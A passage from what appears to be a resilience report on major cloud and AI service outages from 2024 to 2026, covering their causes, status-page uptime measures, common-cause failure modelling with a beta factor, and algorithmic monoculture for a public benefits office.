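At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy that triggered the new check arrived with some fields mistakenly left blank. Google's systems copied it to every region "within seconds", according to the report quoted by Willison (2025). Service Control crashed worldwide on the blank fields, restarted, read them again and crashed again. Engineers had an emergency switch that bypassed the new check, and most regions recovered within two hours. One American region, us-central1, took three because its policy database was overloaded, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. BestHub attributes the overload to restarting programs that all queried the database at once. Computing and streaming that customers already had running mostly continued, as BTW Media notes,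 but customers who needed a new machine or a routing change might not have been able to get one.

A bad setting did similar damage at Microsoft on 29 October 2025. Azure Front Door is a content delivery network, a worldwide group of machines that receive requests close to users and pass those requests to the websites behind the network. Uptime Institute's *What the Azure outage revealed about internet fragility* (2025) explains that such a network carries traffic over one private backbone under unified control, whereas the ordinary internet uses many independent networks. An inadvertent change to customer settings passed Microsoft's checks, and machines across the global fleet failed to load properly, as ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) observed from outside Microsoft.

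Microsoft had put many of its own products behind Front Door. Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and the Azure Portal, the website where customers manage their cloud services, all became very slow, according to InfoQ (2025). SA Observer names Delta and Alaska Airlines among the companies hit hardest. The outage lasted from 15:41 to 00:05 UTC, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), but some effects lasted longer. Two days later, a customer asked on Microsoft's forum when customers could change their own Front Door settings again (Podlawski, 2025). A Microsoft moderator gave the date as 5 November, a week after the outage.

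### A clean-up job that deleted a live address

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the October 2025 outage to two copies of the same program interfering with each other, not to a faulty release.

DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Computers find it through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into network addresses much as a phone book turns a name into a number. The addresses change constantly, so AWS had automated the updates. A component called the Planner regularly wrote a new list of addresses, known as a plan, and three copies of another component, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS ran three copies at separate sites so that the failure of one would not matter. In its Northern Virginia region, late in the evening of 19 October, the following happened:

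1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in use and started work, but then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied the latest one everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its own, which was now very old. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
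4. The fast Enactor began a routine clean-up of plans many generations out of date. One of them was the old plan that had just gone back into use, and deleting it removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The deletion also left the automation in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could repair the entry and engineers had to fix it by hand. They found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but the outage went on for another twelve hours.

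Restoring EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, took most of that time. EC2 tracks its physical servers through leases, which it renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. Many leases had expired during the night. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines to empty the queues. New virtual machines then started without working network connections. Automatic health checks classed some of these as faulty and took good capacity out of service.

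Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. An institution with a backup already running elsewhere in the region could probably have used it, but one that planned to start its backup when needed would have been unable to start it.

BetaNews' *2025's biggest internet outages and what caused them* counts more than 17 million user reports about the outage, more than for any other that year. heise online's *AWS Outage* describes how it took the messaging service Signal offline for hours. Some effects reached far beyond Virginia. For an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, could not use one common type of login anywhere in the world, because the software looked up user groups through a service in Virginia. A dependency map that listed a data centre in Frankfurt would not have shown this dependency.

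### Three ordinary conditions and a hidden bug

The Microsoft failure of 12 November 2026 stopped email, Teams calls, shared documents and the Copilot AI assistant. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "one of the biggest outages of all time" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Microsoft Outage*).

The cause was a defect in Microsoft's July update to the gateway servers through which users reach their email. The defect made parts of a Windows process block one another until the server ran out of memory and processing power. Microsoft had tested the update under load and released it worldwide without trouble. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the tests concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the blocking was worse on newer machines with more. Testing the weakest machines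 is usually sensible because they tend to fail first.

The defect did no visible harm for more than three months. According to Microsoft's final report (2026), three conditions then combined to set it off: maintenance had reduced the number of servers, traffic from Teams had moved to the email gateways, and usage in North America was at its peak. Microsoft describes this combination as normal, and as harmless without the defect. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the next one, which had the same defect. Within two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

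The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) describes 15 hours of scattered server failures before Microsoft realized it had a serious problem, and another 15 before it began installing a fix. Undoing recent updates, the usual first remedy, had no effect because the faulty update was months old. When servers came back online, they immediately received all the waiting traffic and failed again. Customers were affected from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Hospitals, police departments and schools lost service, and some doctors could not tell patients about changes to their medication. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that a few messages were permanently lost.

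Microsoft's explanation changed as its engineers learned more. During the outage, the company said that increased traffic was not the cause, then pointed to an earlier network capacity upgrade. Three days later, in its preliminary report, it blamed the July defect, the extra traffic from Teams and an unrelated issue that had removed nearly 14% of the servers. In its final report, it attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. A threat model based on the first day's account would include the wrong cause.

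### How the same few mechanisms recur

| Outage | Did a bad change reach everything at once? | Did automation act on bad data? | Did recovery depend on what had failed? | Was there a surge on restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, crashed machines could not fetch the correction | No |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly, the public status page failed too | Yes, in one region |
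| AWS, October 2025 | No, the fault was in one region | Yes | Yes, internal repair tools needed the database | Yes |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly, the customers' management site ran behind it | Engineers restored service in stages |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | No, it lay dormant after release | Partly, traffic went to servers about to fail | Partly, administrators lost management pages | Yes |

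Releasing the file in stages would probably have confined the CrowdStrike crash to a small group of customers. It would not have caught the faults at Google and Microsoft 365, which appeared only under unusual conditions.

Every outage in the table involved automation that worked as designed on data its designers had not planned for. Cloudflare, another content delivery network, had two more such outages. In November 2025 a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare recognise bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed across the network. In February 2026 a job that should have removed unused address ranges treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all of them. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the job withdrew about 1,100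 ranges, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, before engineers stopped it. The deletion at AWS and an earlier failure of Azure Front Door, on 9 October 2025, also began with clean-ups. Clean-up jobs have permission to delete things, but they are perhaps easy to overlook because they seem routine.

Health checks can turn a slowdown into an outage. On 29 September 2026, a software update in Microsoft's Sweden Central region emptied a cache (a store of recent answers) at the busiest time of day. Requests went instead to a service behind the cache, and that service's traffic rose to about 20 times the normal level, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. Each copy of the service had to reach a database to pass its health check. The database was healthy, but the surge had used up the available network connections, so copies failed the check and restarted, which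 left fewer to carry the load. Azure's AI services returned errors for six hours, until engineers removed the database requirement from the check.

Customers add to such surges without meaning to. Suppose the benefits office's application immediately retries a failed request three times. During an outage it sends four requests for each claim, so 50 such offices put the load of 200 on a provider that is trying to restart. The standard remedy is exponential backoff, in which software waits one second before the first retry, then two, then four, with a random amount added so that thousands of customers do not all retry at the same moment. Microsoft recommends it to customers in its account of the Swedish outage, and it is one of the few measures in these reports that the office could request from its software vendor.

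### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of a study of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that two properties make accidents inevitable in some systems, however careful their staff.

Perrow's "normal accidents" happen in systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. In a system with complex interaction, parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see at the time. Under tight coupling, each step follows quickly from the one before and there is little slack. A university has complex interaction but few disasters, because its parts are loosely coupled. If one department gets its timetable wrong, the rest have weeks to adjust. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for its operators to follow what is happening. A nuclear plant has both properties,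 so several small failures can combine before anyone can understand them. Such accidents may be rare, but they are a property of the system, and extra safety devices can increase the risk by adding more parts that interact.

Perrow also thought that such systems need contradictory kinds of management. Their complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, but their tight coupling requires strict central control because there is no time to consult.

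The reply came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. These operations were complex and tightly coupled but had far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. The group called them high-reliability organisations and looked for the habits that kept them safe. Staff reported small errors without fear of punishment, rehearsed emergencies constantly and checked one another's work. Rank mattered in routine work, but in an emergency the person who knew most made the decision. If that is right, an organisation can meet both of Perrow's demands by switching between them.

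In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He sided more with Perrow because he found many dangerous near misses in the archives, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the Berkeley group.

The AWS outage fits Perrow's theory closely. AWS ran three Enactors for reliability, and the collision could not have happened with only one. The Microsoft 365 outage also fits, because it required a hidden defect combined with three ordinary conditions. In an online discussion of the AWS report, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in US-East-1 Region* (2025), one engineer urged readers to first read *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short essay by Richard Cook, a doctor who studied medical accidents. Cook argues that complex systems always contain several hidden faults, that disasters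 need a combination of them, and that naming a single "root cause" is therefore misleading.

The CrowdStrike crash is a poor fit for Perrow's theory of normal accidents. A program tried to read a value that was not there, and a single well-chosen test would have revealed the error. The crash probably belongs in Perrow's separate category for accidents that start with one failed component and spread along a foreseeable path. Tight coupling alone made it a global event, because the file reached millions of machines before anyone could react.

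Some evidence also supports the Berkeley group. Google's engineers had prepared an emergency switch for code they had no reason to think was faulty, and the switch worked. On 30 September 2026, a large batch of postponed updates restarted many of Azure's network gateways at about the same time. A premature health check let the updates move on to the second gateway of a pair before the first was ready, so some customers lost both. After about 30 minutes, the gateways went back to a stored copy of their last working configuration, a fallback planned in case the backup failed, and reconnected without help.

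Other cases suggest that operators learn slowly. Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) reports that the Azure Front Door failure of 9 October 2025 involved a bug that staff had already identified. The service failed worldwide again 20 days later. Cloudflare declared an emergency programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" after its outages of late 2025 and had another outage in February, though it has since finished the programme. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a serious DynamoDB outage in the same AWS region in September 2015. There, too, servers overloaded an internal service with repeated requests, and engineers had to hold the requests back before they could restore service. Ten years later a different AWS team met much the same problem without a procedure for it. Goodwins, a commentator quoted by Tsai, blames the length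 of the Microsoft 365 outage partly on the departure of experienced engineers. The Berkeley group would expect such departures to matter, but his remark is an outsider's guess.

These reports cannot settle the dispute, because they describe only failures. Good habits may have prevented many outages that nobody wrote up. Aircraft carriers also change their equipment slowly, while cloud companies change their software throughout the day, so habits that work on carriers may not work at cloud companies. Perrow's account is still more practical for an institution that buys cloud services, because the benefits office cannot reform its provider's culture but can loosen its own coupling. A claim that needs an answer within two weeks can wait a day without harm, provided the office does not promise same-day decisions just because the AI makes them possible.

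### What the outages cost and how long they lasted

Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services for insurers, produced the best-known estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage. It put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Parametrix modeled this figure rather than adding up reported losses. The figure omits small firms, public bodies and companies based abroad, so the worldwide total must have been higher. Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500 airlines together lost about $860 million, while Delta alone claimed to have lost about $500 million. Delta was preparing a legal claim against CrowdStrike, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion.

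General figures for the cost of downtime vary just as much. Haranas cites an average of $1.85 million an hour from New Relic, which counts only "high-impact" outages. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) gives Splunk's figure as about $900,000 an hour. New Relic and Splunk both sell software for detecting outages. Splunk also estimates that the world's 2,000 largest companies lose an average of $300 million a year each to unplanned downtime. At $900,000 an hour, that is 333 hours, or about two weeks, a year, which is plausible only if it includes partial failures of individual systems. In an Uptime Institute survey, 57% of operators said their last major outage had cost more than $100,000.

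None of these averages would suit the benefits office, which has no sales to lose. An outage there would lead to overtime and harm people who go without money, and estimates based on corporate revenue leave out that harm.

Outages are common. IncidentHub tracked 30,246 in the first half of 2026, about 167 a day, though it counts even a local fault at one of Cloudflare's many sites. Most involve no attacker. Splunk attributes about 30% of downtime to cybersecurity and the rest to faults in networks, applications and infrastructure. The drone strikes that damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March are the clear exception among the largest outages of 2026 on Haranas's list. Google's London region went down in October because an underground cable failed and a mistake in the control settings kept replacement power from coming on at once. Banks, courts and hospitals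 had trouble for about six hours.

These outages have also been short. The main disruption lasted 3 hours at Google, about 8.5 at Azure Front Door, 14.5 at AWS and 24 at Microsoft 365. The longest comparable cases lasted about two days. Messageware, which sells protection for email servers, says that Microsoft 365 took roughly 48 hours to recover fully from a failure on 31 August 2026, and California Compute lists a 50-hour outage in a Chinese region of Azure. CrowdStrike's repairs took longer because people had to visit the machines. In all these cases the operator was solvent, had engineers on hand and badly wanted the service back, so the durations don't show how long an outage would last if a supplier closed. Insurers model much longer outages, but this record contains none that long.

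A short outage can still cause a long delay. The time needed to clear a backlog is its size divided by the spare capacity:

T = B ÷ (μ − λ)

A backlog of B claims takes B/(μ − λ) working days to clear, where μ is the number of claims the service can process in a day and λ is the number that arrive. If the AI stops for one working day at the benefits office, which receives 8,000 claims a day, 8,000 claims will be waiting. If the provider's usage limits then let the office process 8,800 a day, 10% more than usual, the backlog would shrink by 800 a day and take ten working days to clear. After three lost days, it would take 30 working days, or six weeks.

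## Estimating how often AI services fail together

Two AI services that share nothing will sometimes be down at the same time by chance. Their outages are correlated if they coincide more often than chance would predict. To tell the difference, the benefits office first needs to know how often each service fails individually.

### How reliable the main services have been

Providers publish their uptime, the percentage of time a service was working, usually for the last 90 days. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the figures in early September 2026. OpenAI reported 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.94% for its programming interfaces (APIs), which other firms' applications use to reach its models. Anthropic reported 99.4% for the claude.ai website and 99.5% for its API. Over 90 days, that is about 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for claude.ai. The office's application uses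 an API, which would be down for about 1.3 hours with OpenAI and 10.8 with Anthropic.

Incident counts look much worse than the uptime figures. OpenAI listed 36 incidents in July and 19 in August. IsDown (2026), a service that gathers companies' status notices, counted 24 incidents at Anthropic in January 2026, lasting 88.8 hours in all (12% of the month), and 14 at OpenAI, lasting 44.8 hours (6%). The uptime figures cover different months, but most of the gap probably arises because a notice can stay open for hours while one model returns a few errors. IsDown found no incidents for Google's Gemini or for xAI, which may mean only that those companies posted no notices.

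Ookla counts complaints instead, through Downdetector, its website where people report that a service is not working. It analysed 3.7 million American reports from January 2025 to April 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). It recorded a disruption day whenever a service drew more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. Four AI services had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* also reports, so 43% of the days in that quarter were disruption days for Claude.

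Some of this increase probably reflects user growth. If Ookla took each median over the whole period, a service that gained many users would pass the threshold far more easily in 2026 than in 2025. Downdetector can also fail along with the services it tracks. Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 impaired Downdetector for 22 hours, according to Pingoru's *Ookla incident* (2025).

Researchers have mostly studied why a single service fails. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) finds that infrastructure was the main cause of language model incidents in Microsoft's services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Infrastructure deserves the most attention for joint failures, because competing providers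 can rent the same data centre but each configures its own models.

### What a status page leaves out

Anthropic's status page appears to run on Statuspage, a product of the software company Atlassian. Under the rules in Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*, the published figure is

uptime = 1 − (major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes) ÷ total minutes

The software counts only 30% of the length of a partial outage, which affects some users but not all, as downtime. It does not count slow service, or "degraded performance", at all. If all of claude.ai's 13 hours of recorded downtime came from partial outages, some users had trouble for 43 hours. Companies can also edit the record afterwards, and Atlassian suggests that a good record can serve as "a sales tool".

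OpenAI's page appears to use software from another firm, incident.io. According to the firm's guide, *Status Pages*, this software counts partial outages in full, though it too treats degraded performance as uptime. An hour-long partial outage would therefore subtract 60 minutes from OpenAI's recorded uptime and 18 from Anthropic's, so the two percentages cannot be used to rank the companies. Both percentages are also averages, and OpenAI's *Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex* (2026) warns that availability for an individual customer depends on its subscription, its model and the features it uses.

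Independent trackers, by contrast, can overstate how long an outage lasted. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) lists a 115-hour incident that began when some new users could not sign up through Apple. The tracker closes an incident only after everything has looked normal for 15 minutes, so other faults that arose in the meantime kept this one open. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 17 November 2026* (2026) lists a 23-hour incident that started with late billing data.

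Official notices often come late as well. In *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*, Barua (2026) found that when part of Microsoft's cloud failed on 23 July 2026, the companies that depended on it took very different lengths of time to admit they had a problem. The quickest took a few minutes.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all began to fail within about 80 minutes of each other. Walker (2026) wrote that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The sequence below comes from the companies' notices and statements and some outside monitoring.

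| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37–12:56 | Claude Sonnet 5 returns errors, which Anthropic logs as a separate incident |
| 13:26 | Anthropic starts investigating errors in its larger models |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and through its API |
| 13:41 | Anthropic reports that it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex fail for some users |
| 14:45–15:15 | Outside monitors record failures in Gemini's API |
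| 15:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 15:25 | All but two of the affected Claude models have recovered |
| 16:16 | The errors in Claude end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI declares its incident resolved |
| 17:07 | Grok's outage ends |

The Claude times after 13:00 come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which preserves Anthropic's notices. Grok's end time is calculated from the duration of 3 hours and 37 minutes given in eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. OpenAI's times changed after the event. An early copy in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) says OpenAI began investigating at 14:58 and applied the fix at 15:50. A copy from several days later, in IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), gives these times as 14:43 and 15:17. The times in the later copy match what OpenAI told the press, so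 the company probably corrected its record.

SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok, gave the clearest explanation. It blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to Grok's users and to "our impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Elon Musk promised corrective action, but the company did not say what had failed or name the partners. Anthropic, which rents capacity at the centre, is the obvious candidate.

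CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Anthropic called its outage an "infrastructure issue" and named no outside supplier. A few days earlier, Anthropic had publicly blamed a cloud provider for a different fault. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that a "routing error" had made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users. OpenAI has since added a write-up to its status page, and anyone relying on the first day's press reports should check them against that write-up. Anthropic does not appear to have published one.

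The timing, the lease and the error message all suggest that the Memphis outage hit Claude. Claude's users saw "529 Overloaded", which IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) takes as a sign of too little server capacity. Losing a data centre would have that effect, but so would many other faults. However, Anthropic logged its errors four minutes before the recorded start of SpaceXAI's outage, although start times on status pages are rarely exact to the minute.

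The evidence for a cause common to all three is weaker. Some early coverage blamed a region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck found no such failure in Microsoft's records. Amazon and Google reported no cloud downtime that day either, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*). Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) concluded that public information had not confirmed a shared cause.

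It is doubtful that Gemini failed at all. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists Gemini's outage among those "confirmed by the companies", but Google confirmed nothing. Downdetector received about 500 complaints about Gemini, compared with more than 35,000 about ChatGPT. There is better evidence in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026), which cites Ars Technica for a rise in API failures seen by outside monitors. Those failures lasted from 14:45 to 15:15, almost exactly as long as ChatGPT's worst trouble. People and software switching from ChatGPT to Gemini could have produced that pattern, though nobody has shown that they did.

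### How much overlap chance would produce

If two services fail independently, the share of time when both are down is the product of their separate shares. With shares of 0.006 for claude.ai and 0.0036 for ChatGPT, the product is 0.0000216, or about 2.8 minutes in 90 days. On 3 September, Claude's stated window (13:26 to 16:16) and ChatGPT's (14:43 to 15:17) overlapped for 34 minutes, about twelve times the overlap expected in 90 days. If ChatGPT's window runs until OpenAI closed the incident at 16:55, the overlap is 93 minutes.

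The 34-minute overlap is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it looks, because 2.8 minutes is an average over many quarters, most of which would have no overlap. If every outage lasted an hour, independent failures of these two services would overlap about once every 2.6 years, for 30 minutes on average. An overlap of 34 minutes is therefore roughly as long as we would expect from a coincidence.

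Selection weakens the evidence further. Journalists wrote about 3 September because several services had failed together, and they would have done the same for Claude and Gemini or for ChatGPT and Grok. These four services make six pairs, so if every pair had a similar record, chance alone would produce an overlap in at least one pair about every five months. ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity had already failed together one morning in June 2024, an outage that Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* called "unprecedented".

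The result also depends heavily on what counts as an outage. IsDown recorded some kind of incident at Anthropic for 88.8 of the 744 hours in January 2026, and at OpenAI for 44.8. Independent incidents that long would overlap for more than five hours a month, so by this measure 34 minutes of overlap is not unusual. The Claude outage was also partial. Anthropic's list of affected models included several versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus but no Sonnet or Haiku model. An office using Sonnet 5 would have had 19 minutes of trouble, all of it before Grok or ChatGPT failed.

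Chance is a much less plausible explanation when three services fail at once. If Grok were also down 0.5% of the time, in hour-long outages, all three would be down together by chance about once in 350 years. But if the Memphis outage stopped both Grok and Claude, only ChatGPT's failure would have to be a coincidence, and not a great one. OpenAI logged 55 incidents in July and August, mostly small ones, so a random period as long as Claude's outage had about a 10% chance of containing the start of one. The most likely explanation is therefore a shared cause for Grok and Claude and an unrelated fault at OpenAI, though the companies' public statements confirm neither.

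The evidence is much better for 23 July 2026, when ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API returned errors for much of the day. OpenAI (2026) blamed an unnamed infrastructure provider, whose routine network maintenance had spread to more devices than intended and removed routes into and out of a region. Petri's *Microsoft* describes the same mistake in Azure's West US region. Microsoft and OpenAI also reported the same start time, 14:44 UTC (7:44 a.m. Pacific time).

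A daily count like Ookla's could easily treat the problems Claude and ChatGPT both had on 23 November 2026 as a joint failure. But Claude's errors ended at 11:08 UTC and ChatGPT's began at 15:50, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) and *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). An office with both services could have switched between them and worked all day.

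### Why services with separate suppliers can fail together

Even if failures at rival AI services were proven to be correlated, that would not prove the services share a supplier. The simplest other explanation is that most customers want answers during the same office hours, so the services run closest to their limits at the same time.

Suppose two services are each down 1% of the time in the busiest eight hours of the day and 0.25% of the time in the other sixteen, which averages to 0.5%. If their failures are otherwise independent, both are down 0.01% of the time in the busy hours, four times the estimate based on the daily average. Over the whole day, the true rate is only 50% higher than that estimate. The benefits office works in the busy hours, so the higher rate applies to it.

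Launch days and release schedules can also make AI services fail at the same time, even if the services don't share a hosting provider. A new model attracts many users while the software that runs it is still new, and rival companies sometimes launch in the same week. Engineers at different companies also tend to release changes on weekday mornings, when colleagues are around to help if something breaks.

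When an AI service fails, its users can switch to a rival, whose service then slows or stops under the extra load. ITPro found people suggesting on the day that this had happened to ChatGPT on 3 September. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after Claude and Grok, but the errors its users saw fit less well. They were "404" errors, which normally mean that a request has reached a place where the page does not exist, so they suggest misdirected traffic more than excess traffic. This agrees with OpenAI's explanation. The two can be hard to separate, though, because misdirected traffic can itself cause an overload, as it did on 14 July, when a faulty routing change at OpenAI sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity.

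A tally of outages can also count one failure more than once. The coding tool Cursor reported a major incident on 3 September and blamed errors at Anthropic, according to Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026). Listing this as separate Cursor and Claude outages would count the same fault twice.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear safety engineers encountered common-cause failures in the 1970s, in reactors with duplicate pumps and generators. Their beta-factor model accounts for these failures with one extra number, β, the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicate.

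Let q be the unavailability of each service, meaning the fraction of time it is down. A fraction βq then comes from common causes and stops both services. The remaining (1 − β)q is independent and stops both only by coincidence:

P(both down) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.5% and β = 5%, the first term is 0.025% and the second is about 0.0023%. Both services are down together 0.027% of the time, nearly eleven times the 0.0025% expected if they failed independently. Common causes account for more than 90% of this joint downtime, even though they cause only 5% of each service's failures.

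The benefits office sends about two million claims a year through its AI. Suppose it has a second provider, each provider is down 0.5% of the time, failures are spread evenly through the day, and failover works instantly. With one provider, about 10,000 claims a year would arrive during an outage. With two, the number arriving while both are down depends mostly on β.

| β | Both down, minutes in 90 days | Compared with independence | Claims a year that find both down |
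|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 × | 50 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 × | 150 |
| 5% | 35 | 11 × | 550 |
| 20% | 132 | 41 × | 2,000 |
| 50% | 325 | 100 × | 5,000 |

The 35 minutes at β = 5% is close to the length of the 3 September overlap only by coincidence. A single event that people noticed because of its size is not enough to estimate β.

A backup can cut downtime by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 when β is 5%. In this model, adding a third provider would reduce joint downtime only from 35 minutes a quarter to 32, because a common cause disables that one too. This estimate is too pessimistic if the third provider uses different suppliers, and engineers have extended the model to give pairs and larger groups of components separate shares. The basic version also assumes that the components are identical and that each is either working or not, so it describes partial outages poorly.

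Engineers commonly assume a β between 1% and 10% for industrial hardware. The β for AI services may well be higher. OpenAI published write-ups on at least five incidents in July 2026. It blamed its own routing change for the one on 14 July and its own configuration update for the one on 25 July. It attributed the login failures of 21 July and the network failure of 23 July to unintended maintenance by an infrastructure provider. The fifth, on 19 July, began with cloud maintenance that OpenAI did not clearly assign to anyone. Two or three of the five therefore started with infrastructure that a rival might also rent.

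That does not put β at 40% or 60%, because a supplier's mistake disables a second provider only if that provider uses the same supplier in the same place and cannot move its work elsewhere. Maintenance on one company's login database would not affect a rival. Five write-ups are also a tiny sample, and OpenAI chose which incidents to explain. Still, the write-ups suggest that the office should weigh failures by length as well as number. The network failure of 23 July lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes, ten times as long as the disruption from OpenAI's own routing change on 14 July. If failures at shared suppliers usually last longer, they will account for a larger share of downtime than of incidents.

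The office can improve its log of interruptions by sending both providers a short test claim every minute, using the exact models it depends on. It should decide beforehand what counts as a failure, for example three unanswered tests in a row, and count every overlap, including those the press didn't report. Even then the estimate will be rough. If the office logged 50 failures at the main provider in a year and three of them also stopped the backup, the estimate of β would be 6%, but with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%.

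Until it has such a log, the office has to choose a range for β from its dependency map. For two providers with no known supplier in common, 1% to 20% would be a cautious choice, so between 150 and 2,000 claims a year would arrive while both services were down. If the map shows both running in the same leased building, β could be 50% or more, and the second contract would at best halve the downtime.

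## Testing whether different models make the same mistakes

An AI service can harm claimants without going down. Suppose the benefits office's model misreads the income of people who are paid every four weeks. About once a year they have two paydays in one calendar month, and the model treats this as a doubled income and refuses the claim. If the mistake affects 1% of the 8,000 claims automated each day, the office wrongly refuses 80 people a day. No error message appears, the provider's status page shows a working service, and the first successful appeals come weeks later.

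If 50 offices of this size use the same model, they wrongly refuse 4,000 people a day between them. This monoculture also makes the fault harder to find. A ministry that compares refusal rates would notice one office that refused far more people than the other 49, but when all 50 make the same mistake, none stands out. Insurers could end up in a similar position. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, warns that insurers who reuse the same models come to depend on the same predictions.

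A second model from another provider would catch the mistake only if it read the payslips differently. Researchers have compared the errors of several hundred models, and the results are a reason to doubt that one model can reliably check another.

### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

The best-known theoretical result on monoculture does not depend on a fault or sudden shock. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

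A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. Of three applicants, one is worth $20,000 to whichever firm hires her, one is worth $2,000 and one is worth nothing. Every ranking is either correct or exactly backwards. A recruiter gets it right 80% of the time and the algorithm 90% of the time, and the two recruiters' mistakes are independent. On average, a firm then gains the following:

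| This firm uses | If the other firm uses its recruiter | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | $10,280 | $9,540 |
| The algorithm | $11,540 | $10,000 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both choose it, each averages $10,000, less than the $10,280 each would average with two recruiters. Two recruiters miss the best applicant only when both have the ranking backwards, which happens 4% of the time. The algorithm has it backwards 10% of the time, and then both firms miss her.

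Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top choice in each must still be better on average than the runner-up. A firm must also do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however good the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will sensibly adopt, even though both would do better if neither used it.

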